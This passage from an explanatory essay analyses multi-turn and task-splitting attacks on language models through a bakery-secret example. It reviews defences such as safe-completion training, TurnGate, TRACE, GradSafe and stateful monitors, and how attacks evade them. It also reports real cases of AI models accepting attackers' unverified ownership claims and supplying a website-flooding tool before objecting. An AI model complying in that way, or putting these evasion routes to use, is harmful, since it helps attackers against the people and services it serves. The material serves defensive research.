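Suppose any replay of a two-turn attack has a 15% chance of success, whether or not it includes the first request. The last request alone succeeds in 15% of cases, and replaying both requests succeeds in 15% of the remaining 85%, or about 13% of all cases. If the average excludes cases where neither replay works, about 54% of the rest (15 out of 28) appear to need only the last request, even though the first request makes no difference. The result would also be 54% if replaying both requests always worked and the last request alone worked 54% of the time,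 in which case the first request would make a large difference. Repeated replays would distinguish between these two cases, and Wei and colleagues suggest them as a way to get more robust estimates.

The 54% and 64% also describe only successful attacks, so they don't mean that an attacker who skips the first turn will succeed more than half the time. In a separate analysis of unsuccessful X-Teaming attacks, the researchers measured how many requests it took to get back to the highest score, and again part of the conversation was often enough.

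### Changing one earlier turn

A more direct test of the context route keeps the last request the same and changes only what came before. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed one earlier exchange at a time and had the model answer the final request again. In attacks that had succeeded, 47.1% of these removals led to a safe reply, and the rest did not change the outcome. In attacks that had failed, 5.9% of removals led to a harmful reply, so an earlier turn can occasionally keep an attack from succeeding.

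This is evidence that earlier turns often matter, but 47.1% probably overstates how often. A second attempt may produce a safe reply even when the history is unchanged, and a sample of successful attacks will include some that succeeded by chance. Rerunning the final request with the full history would show how many outcomes change by chance. The figure could also be too low, because if two exchanges contain the same useful fact, removing either one alone changes nothing and both look unnecessary.

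*DailySafe* (2026) has a cleaner design, although it concerns everyday safety rather than attacks. In one of its 60 cases, a garage has 2.10 metres of clearance, and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. The final request, the pictures and the assistant's earlier replies are identical in both versions. Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, answered each version three times.

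The models supported the plan in 3% to 17% of runs when the earlier message made it dangerous, and in 71% to 85% when the message removed the danger. Current models can therefore give opposite answers to the same request because of a single fact several messages earlier. This was the desired behaviour here, and a model would need the same sensitivity to earlier messages to notice that a harmless-looking completion request follows from something it should protect. But the researchers changed what the user had said, so the results don't show whether changing the assistant's own answer would have a similar effect.

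### What this means for comparison answers

A comparison followed by a completion request takes only two exchanges, so the length of the conversation can hardly matter. The comparison also isn't an extra attempt, because it doesn't ask for the protected values. If the pair succeeds more often than a completion request alone, with the same number of attempts at the values, the comparison must have contributed to the success.

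None of these experiments measured the effect of an earlier answer that names the deciding factors. Their earlier turns included build-up, changes of approach and plain persistence. The nearest test is Miao and colleagues' study of invented conversation histories, but they removed the earlier answer and the follow-up request together, so the effect of the answer alone can't be separated out.

Average results for multi-turn attacks are weak evidence about any particular technique, because one technique can account for most of the advantage. *APort Vault* (2026) tested attempts to make AI agents send payments they weren't permitted to make. Attacks involving forged receipts succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Attacks that relied on a false claim of authority succeeded in 5 of 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 of 17,666 multi-turn attempts. *Eliciting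 Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that multi-turn testing had a higher success rate for some tasks and models but not others, although later turns always revealed some new failures.

The effective horizon can't fill this gap, because it depends on how the attacker words the last request. Suppose two visitors learn the same thing from the comparison. If one then asks for "the proving time and steam setting", the request may get the same answer in a new session, which gives a horizon of one. If the other asks for "the two settings you mentioned", the request will probably fail in a new session, because nothing there identifies the settings, and the horizon will be two.

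Most of these studies also score only the model's output, not what the attacker has learned. A low success rate for the pair would therefore show that the assistant kept the values secret in that conversation, but not that its comparison was harmless.

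## What the first answer should contain

Even if the assistant never reveals the two values, the bakery's owner has to decide how it should answer when the visitor asks why the house loaf has the better crust. The assistant could explain fully, refuse, give a verdict without reasons, or answer generally without the decisive details.

Suppose an apprentice at a bakery in another town is getting pale, soft loaves and asks the assistant the same question as the visitor. The apprentice has a different oven and doesn't need the house loaf's exact values, but does need to know what to change.

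### Four policies at the bakery

In the earlier case, the assistant will give the visitor the values of any two settings before it starts refusing. A policy is then safer if it leaves the visitor with a smaller chance of a working recipe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), has a scale we can use for the apprentice. A reply scores 1 if it has no value to the user, 2 if it offers only background or cautions, 3 if it partly answers the question or offers a concrete alternative, and 4 if it answers fully. The scores below are illustrative.

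| Policy | Reply to the comparison question | Visitor's chance of a working recipe | Helpfulness to the apprentice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Proving time and steam make the difference | 100% | 4 |
| General answer | One difference is in the dough and the other is in the baking | 19% | 3 |
| Verdict without reasons | The house loaf has the better crust | 14% | 1 |
| Refusal | The assistant can't discuss the house loaf | 14% | 1 |

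The visitor learns from the general answer that one important setting concerns the dough and the other concerns the baking. Four of the six settings are for the dough (flour blend, water, salt and proving time) and two are for the baking (oven temperature and steam), so 8 of the 15 possible pairs remain. The visitor's best plan is to ask for one value of each kind. This finds both important settings one time in eight and exactly one of them half the time. Guessing any missing values raises the chance of getting both to 19%.

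The apprentice learns one change to make to the dough and one to make in the oven, which is a reasonable start. A verdict alone would be enough only for a customer choosing between two loaves.

On these figures, the general answer seems like a good choice, but much depends on its wording. "It's partly the steam" sounds just as vague but leaves only 5 pairs. A general answer may also help the visitor's next request through the context route, while a refusal might hinder it.

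### Training a model to answer within limits

OpenAI used to train its chat models to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical figures about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the more neutrally worded request in full and refused the other.

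Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, rewards the model for what its reply contains. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer to a harmless request, high-level guidance where the details would be risky, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the replies that earn a high reward, which is

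*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *s* is a safety score, from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance, with minor violations in between. The helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1, can be high because the reply does what the user asked or because it helps indirectly, for example by suggesting a safe alternative.

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, helpfulness can't make up for serious harm. Suppose a curt refusal has *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, a general answer has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, and a full but dangerous answer has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous answer's reward would be 1.0, barely less than the refusal's 1.1.

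OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to fit this approach. The model now considers whether its reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", rather than whether the user is seeking advice on doing something wrong. It can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse a user who states a plan to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

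### What OpenAI found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models in one pair were built much like OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. A flat refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and a refusal that adds some safety advice or a useful alternative scores at least 2, so a small change to a refusal can raise its score by a point. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

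The remaining unsafe replies were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the work, attributes this to the model being more careful with risky content even when it complies.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies and 87% of the refusal-trained model's replies as safe. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

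OpenAI has kept the approach for its newer models. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports a "safe completion rate", the share of difficult conversations in which the model's replies and actions stay within policy. Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation and was less likely to add judgmental caveats to harmless answers. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to safe completions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps the same category of tests.

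### Judging the answer instead of the person

The visitor and the apprentice type the same words, so a model that infers intent from the question has to treat them alike or guess. A user with something to hide can also easily reword a question, as the fireworks example shows. Judging the reply works better because the operator controls it and can inspect all of it.

This approach can reward a reply that is safe by itself but helps a later attack, because both of OpenAI's scores depend on the prompt and the final reply, not on what the user might ask next. If the bakery's policy prohibited only the values, the full explanation would score 1 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and training would encourage the model to give it. The owner could lower the safety score of any reply that makes the secret easier to obtain, but would then need a way to measure how much easier.

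Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model can disclose harmful information without directly answering the harmful question. In the bakery example, even a refusal could do this. If the assistant answers the comparison question by saying it can't reveal the proving time or the steam setting, it has named the pair, and the visitor learns as much as from the full answer. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request also listed the details it wouldn't provide, but this gave nothing away because the user had listed them first.

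Selective refusals can also reveal the answer. Suppose the assistant says that neither salt nor flour affects the crust, but declines to discuss steam. The visitor can infer that steam affects it. To avoid this, the assistant would have to decline all six questions, including the four with harmless answers.

This matters for designs that try to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for adjusting a model's replies as it generates them, keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This is clearly better for the apprentice than a bare refusal. But the explanation has to be one the assistant would give whatever the secret was, such as "I can't discuss the house loaf's recipe, but I can help you test your own."

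### Withholding answers at random

None of these policies comes with a guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism that does, at a price. For each question, the system either returns the model's real answer or returns something that reveals nothing, such as an empty reply. The probability of returning the real answer is

*t* = min(ε / *L*<sub>max</sub>, 1)

where ε is again the limit on average leakage for one reply and *L*<sub>max</sub> is the worst-case leakage, the most that any question could extract on average without the mechanism. The bakery's worst case is a reply containing the whole secret, which leaks 9.91 bits to a visitor who starts with nothing. If the owner allows 1 bit, *t* is 1/9.91, or about 0.10.

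Honest users then get about a tenth of the value they would have had, because nine replies in ten are empty. The mechanism in effect chooses at random between the full answer and a refusal. It refuses a simple question about salt as often as a request for the entire card, because *t* depends on the worst question anyone could ask.

The owner could soften this by calculating *t* separately for each question. The comparison reveals only 0.06 bits to a visitor with no prior information, so the assistant could always answer it. But it reveals 3.91 bits to someone who has already overheard the two values, and to guard against this person, the owner could let the assistant answer only about 26% of the time.

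The guarantee limits only average leakage, so a single conversation can still reveal the whole secret. If visitors ask for the whole secret and the model would otherwise give it, one in ten gets it and the other nine get nothing, which averages to 1 bit. Asking ten times raises a visitor's chance to about 65%. To keep the total for ten questions within 1 bit, the owner would have to allow only 0.1 bits per question, which lowers *t* to about 1%. The apprentice can also ask again, but any rule that makes repetition useful to the apprentice would help the visitor too.

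The calculation holds only if an empty reply reveals nothing, which is true here because the system withholds answers at random, unlike in the selective refusals above. The figure of one tenth also depends on an empty reply being worthless to an honest user, so a system that returned a harmless but useful message instead would do better.

The hardest part is finding *L*<sub>max</sub>, because it has to cover every question an attacker could ask and every starting belief the owner wants to guard against. We can list the possibilities in the bakery, but nobody can list them for a real model. Even in the bakery, if the owner also plans for a visitor who thinks the true recipe has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, perhaps because a rival has misled them, the worst case rises to 19.9 bits and *t* falls to 5%.

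Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism with this guarantee, an honest user can learn a lot from a reply only if their question has little to do with the attacker's, or if the reply makes the attacker more confident in a permitted answer. The assistant could therefore freely answer questions about sourdough starters or opening hours, but it could tell the apprentice little, because the apprentice asked for the same fact that the visitor needs.

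### Rewriting answers to mislead an attacker

Another defence leaves the information in the answer but interferes with the attacker's use of it. Many automated attacks rely on a judge model that scores each reply for harmfulness, so the attacker can tell which requests are making progress. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites every reply before the user sees it. A small language model changes the wording so that a judge will usually rate the reply as more harmful than the original, and a separate check rejects any rewrite that changes the meaning.

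Making a reply look more harmful improves safety because the attacker thinks the attack is going well. Some attacks stop early because the judge wrongly scores a harmless reply as a success. In others, the attacker bases later requests on one that achieved nothing.

The researchers tested D-Judge on GPT-4o with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming. The average attack success rate fell from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best of the ten existing defences they tried reduced it only to 40.4%. They judged success by the model's original reply at the point where the attack stopped, so fooling the attacker into stopping too soon counted as a successful defence.

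An attacker can avoid that mistake by continuing after the judge reports success. When X-Teaming did this, it succeeded 30.8% of the time, up from 17.0% with early stopping but well below the 73.0% it achieved with no defence. Telling the judge that someone might have rewritten the replies didn't help the attacker, but using a different judge model did. In a separate test with another scoring scale, X-Teaming's success rate under D-Judge was 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge and 34.8% with GPT-5.4.

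The rewriting makes replies somewhat worse and slower for ordinary users. GPT-4's average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, with larger losses in writing and the humanities. Gong and colleagues note that this test also uses a language model as its judge, so D-Judge may have distorted its scores as well. Scores on a test of following precise instructions hardly changed. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and averages 1.5 attempts per reply in ordinary conversations, which adds about two and a half seconds to a 300-token answer.

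Rewriting also has a drawback that these scores may not measure, which is that honest users would get the rewritten reply too. In one of the researchers' examples, the original reply describes how some people infringe copyright and what the penalties are, and the rewritten version presents the same facts as instructions.

For the bakery, D-Judge's main limitation is that its rewrites preserve the meaning. People who checked a sample agreed that 90% of the rewrites accepted by the automatic check gave as much usable information as the original. A rewritten explanation of the crust would therefore still name proving time and steam, and a visitor could decide what to ask next without a judge's score. The attacker built by Glukhov and colleagues, which collects facts from each reply, should be similarly hard to mislead. D-Judge defends against automated attacks that search by score, and its designers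 say it is unlikely to work if the attacker has prepared the requests on another model.

### Many users and a few attackers

The usual objection to withholding explanations is that it harms many honest people to delay a few attackers. The strength of this objection depends on the numbers. Suppose 1,000 people ask the comparison question and ten of them want to copy the loaf. Giving the general answer instead of the full one cuts each copier's chance of getting a working recipe from 100% to 19%, which prevents about eight copies. The other 990 people get a less useful reply. The policy is worthwhile only if one copied recipe does at least 120 times as much harm as one vague answer does to an honest user.

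For a loaf of bread, the owner might reasonably decide either way. If one person in a million were an attacker, the harm would have to be about 1.2 million times as great. Help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people might still cause that much harm. But if the attacker can get the explanation elsewhere, withholding it may prevent nothing, and honest users still lose its full benefit.

Defenders of withholding can reply that a service can match its policy to the danger of the request. It can answer questions about bread freely, give only general principles where details would be dangerous, and refuse where the possible harm is extreme. OpenAI's training already works somewhat like this, since the safety score falls as violations become more severe. The policy can also vary with the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a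 broader range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk, and stricter limits apply to users under 18. Most people don't face the stricter policy, but an honest researcher whom the system flags by mistake will face all of its restrictions.

I think the reply is right in principle, but it relies on the model applying the intended policy, which isn't certain even for severe harms.

 

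The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside testing organisation, describes a test about evading biological screening. An early version of the model rarely refused the test's requests when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

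How much the first answer can safely explain also depends on how the service handles the second request. If the bakery's assistant reliably refused to give any values, a full explanation would no longer help the visitor get the recipe from it, so the assistant could give that explanation to the apprentice. A service that can recognise the completion request by monitoring later turns has less reason to be vague in its first answer.

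## Detecting a sequence across turns, sessions and accounts

Whether a service can recognise a completion request depends on which messages its defences can examine together. This range of messages is a defence's observation scope, and it may cover one turn, one session or several sessions. In the bakery example, a filter can learn very little from a request for "the two settings you mentioned" unless it also reads the assistant's explanation of the crust.

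| Observation scope | What the bakery's defence reads | What it can infer | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | The request for two values, and perhaps the reply | The reply would disclose two settings from a recipe | Whether the visitor knows that only these two matter |
| One session | The refused request for the recipe, the comparison and the completion request | The reply would supply the values of the settings the assistant has just named | What the visitor learned on an earlier visit |
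| Several sessions | All the conversations the bakery can connect to the same visitor | A comparison one week and a request for values the next belong together | Whether two apparent strangers are sharing their answers |

Li and colleagues recommend that monitoring systems report their observation scope and the earliest point at which they could identify the harmful goal. Timing matters because a monitor may score well in a test even if it recognises the visitor's goal only after the assistant has given both values and so revealed the recipe.

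### Why the same request can deserve different decisions

Suppose two people ask which steam setting the house loaf uses. One has just arrived at the website and knows nothing about the loaf, while the other got the proving time from the assistant a minute ago. If both guess whatever they don't know, the answer raises the newcomer's chance of a good loaf from 1/64 to 1/8 and the other person's from 1/8 to 1. An owner who is willing to disclose one value but not both should answer the newcomer and refuse the other person, even though the question and answer are identical.

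To make this decision, the defence needs the assistant's replies as well as the earlier questions. If the assistant had refused to give the proving time, the person who asked for it would be no further along than the newcomer.

Even a complete history can't settle every case, because the apprentice and the visitor may have identical conversations.

### Blocking the reply that completes the answer

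*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a session-level monitor. Before the user sees a reply, TurnGate reads it along with the conversation so far and the latest request, then either passes the reply or replaces it with a refusal.

The aim is to block the first reply that would give the user enough information to do harm. Let *x*<sub>*t*</sub> be everything TurnGate reads at turn *t*, and let *g* be the harmful goal. The turn to block is

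*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *g*) = 1

where Suff is 1 if the information in *x*<sub>*t*</sub> would let a capable person achieve *g*, and 0 otherwise. If the conversation never reaches that point, *t*\* is infinite and the monitor should pass every reply. In the earlier four-turn example, the assistant refused the recipe, named the two settings, gave the proving time and then gave the steam setting, so *t*\* is 4.

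To create training data, Shen and colleagues used an automated attacker that splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking questions and changes direction when the replies are unhelpful. They ran it on 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, and an automated evaluator marked the turn at which the attacker had obtained enough information. They used the same program to hold conversations about 400 harmless goals with similar technical vocabulary. They generated 20 conversations per goal, or 16,000 in total. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make the pass-or-block decision, with penalties for blocking too early, blocking too late and blocking a harmless conversation.

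They tested it on conversations about goals it had not seen in training.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a standard filter | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the full conversation | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
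| Qwen3-4B, trained on labels for whole conversations | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the attacks in time but also interrupted about one harmless conversation in six. Llama Guard let nearly everything through, including the attacks. The model trained on labels for whole conversations missed the fewest attacks but blocked 39% of the harmless conversations. Its training labels showed which conversations ended badly, but not when they went wrong.

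Access to the model's replies doesn't help a monitor much by itself. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it read the full conversation than when it read only the user's messages, but it also blocked fewer harmless conversations. The two versions had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the replies themselves help.

Blocking at exactly the right turn also leaves the visitor with whatever the earlier replies revealed. If TurnGate blocks the bakery assistant's fourth reply, the visitor still knows which two settings matter and the correct proving time, and can find the correct steam setting by baking eight test loaves, one at each setting. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, everything before *t*\* is insufficient, but a leakage measure would count it as partial progress. Some of the early blocks may therefore have protected more than the exact ones did, though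 blocking early also stops honest users.

The harmless conversations in this test used the same kind of language as the attacks but had different goals. In the bakery example, this is like telling the visitor apart from a customer who asks technical questions about sourdough starters. The test doesn't show that TurnGate could tell the visitor apart from an apprentice who wants the same two values.

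TurnGate was also less reliable against persistent attackers and on unfamiliar subjects. An attacker that adapted to TurnGate's decisions achieved 26% of its goals after one round of attempts and just under 68% after five. When trained only on chemistry, TurnGate missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity.

Wei and colleagues later retrained several versions of TurnGate, varying how much later rewards influenced the training of earlier decisions. With the original blocking threshold, the versions in which later rewards had more influence generally did better. When they chose a suitable threshold for each version, the differences almost disappeared. The choice of threshold can therefore matter more than some details of the training.

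### Weighing two readings of a conversation

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) builds the decision about how to respond into the chat model itself. Before each reply, the model looks for eleven signs of manipulation, such as false familiarity, unsupported claims of authority or a task split into small parts. It then makes the best case for a harmless reading of the conversation and the best case for a hostile one, and scores each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

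The bakery visitor who asks for the two values may be a curious home baker, or may be someone who was refused the recipe and is now collecting it in parts. The conversation could support either reading, so a model trained this way might give a limited answer that explains how to test steam settings at home without revealing the bakery's own.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. This training reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. The best of six other defences, STAIR, reduced it to 31.4%. Two of the seven attacks were not used in training, and their success rates fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The same training worked about as well on Qwen3-8B.

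This protection didn't noticeably reduce how often the model fully answered sensitive but harmless requests. It did so for 93.3% of them, compared with 93.0% before the training and 53.1% for STAIR. But these were single requests, so the result doesn't show how often TRACE would refuse an apprentice's follow-up question after a comparison.

TRACE flags and declines more requests as an attack continues. It flagged at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. It allowed 97% of first requests but declined 76% of seventh requests. This suits attacks that escalate slowly, but a comparison followed by a completion request takes only two turns, which leaves little time to gather evidence. TRACE also decides before writing its reply, so unlike TurnGate, it can't check what the reply would disclose.

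### How long the user waits

TurnGate's check is quick, but it needs the complete reply. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service must therefore choose when to show the text. Holding it back until the check is complete delays the first word. If the service shows the text as the model writes it, a later block can't take back what the user has already read.

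With TRACE, the user waits while the model reasons. The model used an average of 251 reasoning tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 during attacks. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, this would add about two and a half seconds per turn in harmless conversations and five during attacks.

Anthropic's newer filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, checks each reply in context while the model is writing it. Anthropic designed it partly to catch attacks that spread harmful information over several harmless-looking fragments. The paper reports that such attacks often become detectable only once the model starts to reply, because the reply puts the fragments back together. Checking the reply helps when the model assembles the fragments, but not when a visitor collects the values in separate sessions.

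A defence can also check each reply after the user has received it. The one described in *THRD* (2026) uses the result to decide how to handle the next turn, so the user never waits for the check. *THRD* argues that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation but does show where the conversation is heading. In the bakery example, this defence could judge the explanation of the crust to be risky and refuse the completion request that follows. If the explanation had already included the two values, the check would come too late to withhold them.

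### An internal warning signal

Some detectors use the model's internals instead of the text. GradSafe, for example, calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make a reply that begins with "Sure" more likely. This change, called the gradient, tends to point in a similar direction for harmful requests, so GradSafe scores a new request by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

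In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when the harmful intent is spread over several turns. They used the 537 jailbreak conversations by Scale AI's human red teamers and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

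The detector's AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were artificial ones about subjects like cooking and travel, but it fell to 0.76 with 2,000 real conversations. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones, so a service that relied on the first test would have greatly underestimated how often the detector flags real conversations. Not all of the difference comes from how people really talk, because the artificial conversations were also shorter and the real ones included some jailbreak text.

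Reading more of the conversation at once didn't improve detection on Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study. The table shows the AUC against real harmless conversations.

| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 | Human attacks, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
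| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The researchers think harmless messages dilute the signal on Llama. On Qwen, the signal was close to chance throughout, and scoring all the messages together worked slightly better. With Crescendo, the gradual attack from Microsoft, most scores were worse than chance, so successful attacks tended to look more innocent than ordinary conversations.

This detector reads only the user's messages, so it can stop a request before the model writes anything. In the bakery example, it would not read the assistant's mention of proving time and steam, so the request for "the two settings you mentioned" would look harmless.

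*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found that a model's internal signs of harmfulness shift during a conversation and often don't match those from single prompts. These signs became more consistent as the conversation went on, which suggests that a detector built for conversations could do better. But in a small pilot with 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, Sheta and colleagues found no improvement when they replaced GradSafe's reference direction with one based on multi-turn attacks.

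### Following one user across sessions

None of these session-level defences can connect a comparison with a completion request that arrives a week later in a new session. A stateful defence can, because it uses a person's earlier requests and the replies to them when it decides about the current one. Brown and colleagues created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses in June 2025 to test such defences.

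The researchers needed questions that leading models could answer but refuse to. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from the WMDP test to be more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. Removing questions on which strong models disagreed left 4,042, and removing those that safety-trained models would answer left 1,227. The researchers then removed questions that weak models could answer, which left the 50 biology questions mentioned earlier and a set on cybersecurity.

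With GPT-5, an attacker who asked these biology questions directly got 1.3% of the answers right, while one who used an improved method of splitting them into smaller questions got 50.6%. On questions that a model was willing to answer, splitting gave worse results than asking directly, so the technique doesn't simply make models more accurate.

Single sub-questions were hard to detect. Llama Guard 3 achieved an AUC of 0.60 on them, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of both raised the AUC to 0.76 for sub-questions and 0.89 for jailbreak prompts.

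One stateful defence scores every message a user sends and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious. A second model then reads these together and decides whether to flag the user. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the second model, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. A record of past messages is apparently more useful to a model that can work out how they fit together.

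Brown and colleagues built each user in this test by sampling 10 to 400 questions. The harmless users asked parts of WMDP questions that leading models answer freely, so they are harder to tell from attackers than most customers would be. The defence produced many more false alarms when only a small share of an attacker's messages were harmful.

Choosing which old messages to read together is a problem in itself, because an ordinary search finds messages about the same subject, but the parts of one project can have different subjects. Liao and colleagues give the example of a robot builder who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. At the bakery, a search for messages similar to "How much steam does the oven use?" might return a café owner's questions about ovens and miss the visitor's question about crust.

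Liao and colleagues trained a small search model to find messages that serve the same hidden goal, even when their wording and subject differ. A safety filter then judges the new message together with the ones the search found. The model has only 22 million parameters, but it was better than much larger general-purpose search models at finding related messages for goals that weren't in its training data. Every filter they tested also caught more harmful requests with this model than with the other trained search models. But the model can only find messages that the service has kept and is allowed to search.

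### When the service can't link the accounts

Sun and colleagues studied what happens when requests for one harmful task arrive from accounts that the service can't connect. They distinguish between a group of requests that appears to come from one user, which the service can see, and a group whose answers actually reach the same person, which the service needs to know about.

Suppose three customers write to the bakery on the same day. One asks why the house loaf has a better crust, another asks how long the dough proves, and the third asks for the oven's steam setting. They may be strangers, or they may be friends who will meet that evening and bake the loaf. The bakery's records are identical in both cases. Sun and colleagues prove that no analysis of the requests can tell such cases apart, however good the model, because the answers are combined where the service can't observe it.

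How well a defence can still work depends on how honest people behave. If honest customers usually ask for sensitive details from established accounts, the bakery can be more careful with new ones. But if many honest customers are also new, that caution will affect them as much as the attackers. The proof for the favourable case assumes that the attacker makes one attempt and doesn't adapt. If attackers can retry, and the service is allowed to block only a small fixed share of honest requests, their chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

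The researchers tested this with 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly. Completing the tasks requires 365 smaller pieces of functionality, for which the researchers also collected 11,393 harmless requests. This addresses the weakness in TurnGate's test, because honest users and attackers want the same information. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

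All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

The 1% limit explains part of this result. The tasks needed about four pieces each. If a defence can't tell attackers from honest users and blocks 1% of all requests for such pieces at random, an attacker gets all four with probability 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or 96%. To stop half the attacks this way, it would have to block about 16% of honest users' requests.

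Despite these results, a stateful defence can stop the attack if the service can reliably group the requests for one task. Otherwise, according to Sun and colleagues, the service needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as better proof of identity, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

### Task splitting outside the laboratory

Attackers have used task splitting in practice. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs from the computers of attackers who had used coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed these files online. The Talos analysis lists "splitting risky actions across multiple sessions and files" among the methods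 that worked.

One example is Hephaestus, an automated attack toolkit. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how its operators divided the work between more than a dozen AI agents with different roles, so that no agent had the full objective. A defence that examined each agent separately would have the same problem as the bakery with its three customers.

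The logs can't show how common splitting is, because they come from attackers who carelessly left them exposed, and the analysis doesn't count how often splitting worked or failed. Splitting was also often unnecessary, since one of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the system under attack, and models frequently accepted the claim without proof.

Two other cases in the logs show the limits of detection. In one, a model began to object to a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after it had supplied a basic working version. In the other, an attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and finished the task with one that had none, so even a timely block would have given little protection.

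Brown and colleagues mention an earlier report about fraudulent job applicants who used language models at each step of recruitment, including cover letters and interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help. A pattern across many accounts might reveal the fraud, but a service looking for that pattern would also have to examine ordinary job seekers' conversations.

### False alarms and stored histories

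When attackers are rare, most of the people a detector flags will be innocent, even if the detector is good. In a hypothetical service with a million users, 100 are attackers. A detector that flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and 9,999 innocent users.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 90 |
| Honest users | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

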